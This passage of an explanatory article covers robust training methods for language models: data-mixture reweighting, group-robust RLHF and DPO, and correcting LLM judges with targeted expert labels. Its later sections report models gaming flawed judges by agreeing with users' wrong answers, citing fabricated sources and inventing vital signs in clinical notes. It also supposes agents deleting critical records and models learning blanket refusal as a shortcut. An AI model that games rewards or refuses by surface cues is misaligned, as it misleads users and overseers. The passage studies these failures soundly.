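| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The large model's average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that a model trained on the default shares reached in 200,000. Four of the five tasks test question answering, so general web text may help more with them than with programming. However, the loss on held-out text also fell in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text, that it has little to learn from very unpredictable text, and that what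 it learns from the domains in between carries over to the rest.

The worst-case training produced a better mix of data but not a good model. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size in every domain. But when an ordinary model was trained for average-case performance on the domain shares the proxy had produced, it beat one trained on the default shares in 19 of the 22 domains. Xie and colleagues think the proxy did worse because group DRO reweights the losses, whereas the final training changes how often each domain appears.

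In a second test, Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on the training data of Google's GLaM model, whose developers had already tuned the shares on the same kind of task used to evaluate DoReMi. DoReMi started from equal shares and did no better than them after one round. After two rounds, it matched the accuracy of the tuned mix without having used the tasks. Its mix was also similar, with 51% web pages and 22% conversations, compared with 42% and 27% in the tuned mix.

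### Whether a small model can choose for a large one

A mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Xie and colleagues tried proxies of four sizes for the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Proxy size (parameters) | Mean loss across domains | Loss in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (default shares) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
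| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

Every proxy led to lower losses than the default in all 22 domains, so the shares don't have to be precise for the method to work. But the largest proxy did worse than the one with 280 million parameters, and it gave more weight to a different collection of web pages. The shares therefore depend on the training run as well as the data.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes proxy models as an approximation that trades some performance for less computation. It distinguishes methods like DoReMi, which take the mixture directly from the proxy's training, from methods that predict how well untried mixtures will do. RegMix, a method of the second kind, trains small models on many different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts loss from the proportions of each mixture, and uses it to search a much larger number of mixtures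 (*GEM*, 2026).

According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), RegMix assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking as the model grows, while another method, AutoScale, extrapolates a trend in how loss changes with scale. The paper compares these methods with DoReMi and manually chosen shares, using proxies with 1 million parameters and final models with 1 billion. This thousandfold difference makes the test harder than the original DoReMi experiment, where the difference was about thirtyfold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites 2025 results showing that mixtures tuned on small models may not scale well, and argues that the choice of mixture should take model size into account. It also describes DOGE, a successor to DoReMi that estimates each domain's contribution without a reference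 model and produces mixtures that transfer more reliably.

Some researchers avoid the transfer by adjusting the shares while the final model trains, using that model's own losses. ODM works this way, and *DataFlex* (2026) implements both ODM and DoReMi. *DataFlex*'s version of DoReMi changes the weights in steps a tenth as large as the original's, and the step size is another setting that a developer has to choose.

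Developers also keep changing their data, and each change can make the old mixture obsolete. *Olmix* (2026) follows a collection through five revisions, such as adding programming languages and splitting PDF documents by topic. Its search takes about three small training runs for every domain whose share it recalculates. Keeping the old proportions among unaffected domains reduced the total to 216 runs, while recalculating some of them as well took 272. DoReMi takes only two runs per round, but they are longer because Xie and colleagues trained the small models for as many steps as the large one.

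### How a pooled reward follows the majority

Pretraining leaves a model able to continue almost any text, but not necessarily to give the reply a user wants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. If the reward for reply $y$ is $r(y)$, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

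$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Training then raises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for departing from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model under this objective gives each reply $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

The formula assumes that all raters share one reward. Suppose that 80% of them prefer a long answer to a short one nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer the short one nine times in ten. Together, they choose the long answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so the reward model scores it ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, higher. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives the long answer about 35,000 times as often as the short one, even though raters chose the short one 26% of the time.

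*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward can't avoid such errors when groups disagree. With two groups, the pooled preference differs from a group's own by the distance between the groups times the share of raters outside that group. In the example, the groups are 80 points apart, so the error is 0.8 × 80 = 64 points for the minority and 0.2 × 80 = 16 points for the majority. More ratings from the same mix of people don't reduce either error.

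They also trained reward models on different mixes of ratings from two groups and tested them on equal numbers from each. GPT-4 simulated the raters, using written descriptions of what each group liked.

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

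When one group had twice as many raters as the other, the model already predicted the smaller group's choices slightly less accurately than random guessing. Making the groups equal in size made the model's errors similar for both, but the groups still disagreed.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the pooled reward with a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, then maximises the reward of the group that fares worst:

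$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose a medium-length answer is also available, and the rewards are:

| Answer | Majority's reward | Minority's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Short | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pooled raters still prefer the long answer to the medium one, 55% to 45%. If the penalty is small, MaxMin-RLHF chooses the medium answer because that answer gives each group a reward of at least 0.5, whereas alternating between long and short answers gives each group an average of 0. When no acceptable compromise exists, the best the method can do is alternate.

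Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its own raters, and repeat. In their experiments with two groups of simulated raters, this method sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. The developer still has to decide how many groups to look for.

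The MaxMin-RLHF paper first tested its full method on film reviews, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two preferences are compatible, the test shows that a pooled reward can ignore the minority even when satisfying it would make little difference to the majority.

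A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's replies to the original's.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
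| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's large gains for the minority are relative to the 10-to-1 models. The second row is the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Its advantage there is mostly between 1 and 3 points, and the test used only 50 prompts, too few to measure such small differences reliably.

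A common alternative to worst-case training is to maximise a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025) shows that worst-case training amounts to doing this with the least favourable weights. Similarly, DRO amounts to importance weighting with the least favourable target.

### Small groups and noisy ratings

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it calculates a margin

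$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]$$

and minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the average within the worst group instead. The abbreviation of Group Robust Preference Optimization, GRPO, also stands for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimisation.

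Critics can object that a worst-group objective lets a small or careless group determine how a model behaves for everyone, and this does happen in a simple case. Suppose 95% of raters pick the better of two replies nine times in ten, and the other 5% pick at random. The random group's mean loss reaches its minimum of ln 2, or about 0.69, only when the model's margin between the two replies is 0, which means it has learned no preference. Any other margin raises the highest group loss, so worst-group training leaves the margin at 0.

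| Objective | Margin for the better reply | Implied preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all raters | 1.99 | 88% |
| Worst group's loss | 0 | 50% |
| Worst group's loss above its own minimum | 0.92 | 72% |
| Worst case, with weights limited to 10 points above the data | 1.66 | 84% |

The third row subtracts each group's lowest attainable loss, as DoReMi approximately does for domains, and the fourth lets the random group's weight rise from 5% to at most 15%. Both reduce that group's influence, but they treat a genuine minority differently. If the 5% instead prefer the other reply nine times in ten, their lowest attainable loss equals the majority's, so subtraction treats the two groups equally. The weight limit leaves a 78% preference for the majority's choice, so it reduces the influence of a noisy group but also gives a real minority less protection.

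MaxMin-RLHF has a related problem. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to one group's reward for every reply changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues define the harm to a group as a form of regret, the gap between the best reward it could have had and the reward it gets. Adding a constant to the group's rewards doesn't change that gap, but their training objective uses the raw rewards instead.

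Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, include limits on the weights in a method that protects against three kinds of change at once:

- The shares of the groups can move a limited distance from those in the data.
- The prompts within a group can change, which training imitates by shifting the numbers that represent each prompt in the direction that raises the loss.
- A fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels can be wrong.

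The third adds $\rho\, m$ to the loss whenever the margin is positive. In ordinary DPO, the loss on a comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, but with this addition it is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If 5% of labels may be wrong, that margin is about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the preferred reply.

Jian and Yang tested the method on preferences constructed from a dataset of emotional text. They divided the examples into six groups by similarity, then changed the groups' shares, the wording of the prompts and the rule behind the preferences. The results below are for a 500-million-parameter model with all three changed together.

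| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Protection against group changes only | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Protection against prompt changes only | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| All three | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Most of the gain came from the altered prompts. Protecting only against group changes, which is a form of Group Robust Preference Optimization, did slightly worse than ordinary DPO here. When only the groups' shares changed, it raised worst-group accuracy by just 0.6 points. An algorithm formed the groups by sorting text by similarity, so these results are weak evidence about groups of people who disagree.

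In a test with randomly reversed labels, TPO generally did better than DPO but worse than a method designed for that kind of noise. Small groups remain difficult even in theory, because Jian and Yang's bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples from that group.

After all these corrections, developers still have to decide which preferences deserve protection, a moral question that no estimate of noise can settle. Chakraborty and colleagues take the max-min rule from egalitarian theories of social choice, which give priority to whoever is worst off. A developer may accept that rule for preferences about length or tone but reject it for a group that prefers insults or false claims.

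### Choosing which outputs experts should label

Expert ratings are expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with questions about European financial regulation. A model fine-tuned to imitate good answers got the highest scores from the judges, but its answers contained three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. DPO and Group Robust Preference Optimization produced shorter answers with more accurate citations. The judges had given higher scores for more citations without detecting which ones were fabricated.

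A few expert labels can correct a judge if they include the outputs it overrates. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs to label before training begins. The usual practice is to label a sample of the current model's outputs. But if the judge overrates an output that occurs 1.6% of the time, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including it, and training against the judge then makes that output common.

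Their answer is a minimax criterion for collecting data. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label, $h$ the true reward and $r$ the judge's score after correction. Let $\pi_f$ be the model that training would produce with reward $f$, and $\mathcal F$ the set of rewards that the researchers consider possible. If $h$ and $r$ belong to this set, and it contains every average of its members, the trained model's regret is at most

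$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\, C(q)\, \mathrm{Var}_q(h-r), \qquad C(q) = \max_{f \in \mathcal F}\, \max_x \frac{\pi_f(x)}{q(x)}$$

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on the kind of output that the experts labelled. $C(q)$ is large if $q$ rarely selects an output that some plausible reward would make common.

*Envelope sampling* minimizes $C(q)$ by drawing each output in proportion to the highest probability that any model $\pi_f$ gives it. For any distribution $q$, $q(x)$ is at least $\max_f \pi_f(x)/C(q)$ for every output $x$. Since $q$ sums to 1, $C(q)$ can't be smaller than the sum of those highest probabilities, and envelope sampling reaches this minimum. In practice, the researchers assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's. They can then sample outputs from a model trained against the uncorrected judge and keep the less probable ones more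 often.

In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. It initially agreed with the user on 3.1% of the questions, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimising against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

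The correction in this experiment applied only to the exact answers that had labels, so the judge could not generalise from one example of misplaced agreement to another. A second experiment allowed such generalisation. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge scoring them for completeness overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes.

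| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models wrote more complete notes, according to the original judge. This supports choosing labels by where training is likely to lead, though a language model rather than physicians scored the notes' quality. The guarantee also depends on how far the true reward can be from the judge's, which the researchers say a developer typically can't verify.

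A simpler method labels random outputs from the model already trained to score well with the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra preference for improbable outputs was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts. Without that preference, the labels can miss the less common kinds, and training can lead the model to produce those instead once the judge stops rewarding the most common kind.

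### Agents and failures at deployment scale

Envelope sampling chooses among replies to the prompts a developer has, but it can't add kinds of prompts the developer lacks. This limit matters when a model trained for conversation becomes an agent that runs commands, edits files and sends messages. In a conversation, a harmful request is often recognisable from its wording, and the model can avoid harm by declining. An agent might do harm while carrying out a harmless request, for example by deleting the only copy of a company's records when asked to free disk space.

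If safety training contained only conversations, a model could score perfectly by refusing requests that sound dangerous. Like the mouse that learned to run to the corner, it would have learned a rule that matches the intended one only in training. Group DRO over types of conversation could not correct this, because every mixture of conversations still lacks agent tasks. The developer would have to add agent tasks and judge every step the model takes, including those it doesn't mention in its final message. The tests would also need enough agent tasks, because a low average failure rate can hide a high failure rate on a small group, as it did with model 1 and group B.

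Even a failure rate of one in a million is a concern for a widely used model, because 100 million uses would produce 100 expected failures. Preventing all of them would raise the average success rate only from 99.9999% to 100%, so an average-case objective gives a developer almost no reason to work on them unless it penalizes each failure very heavily. An agent can fail at any step, so if each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and a task takes 200 actions, 100 million tasks would produce about 20,000 expected failures.

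Random testing is unlikely to find such failures beforehand. A test of 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need to run about 3 million independent cases, drawn from the same mix of tasks as deployment, without a failure. Developers can find failures with far fewer cases by concentrating tests on situations where failures seem likely. But the failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to the rate in deployment unless the developer knows how much the test overrepresents those situations.
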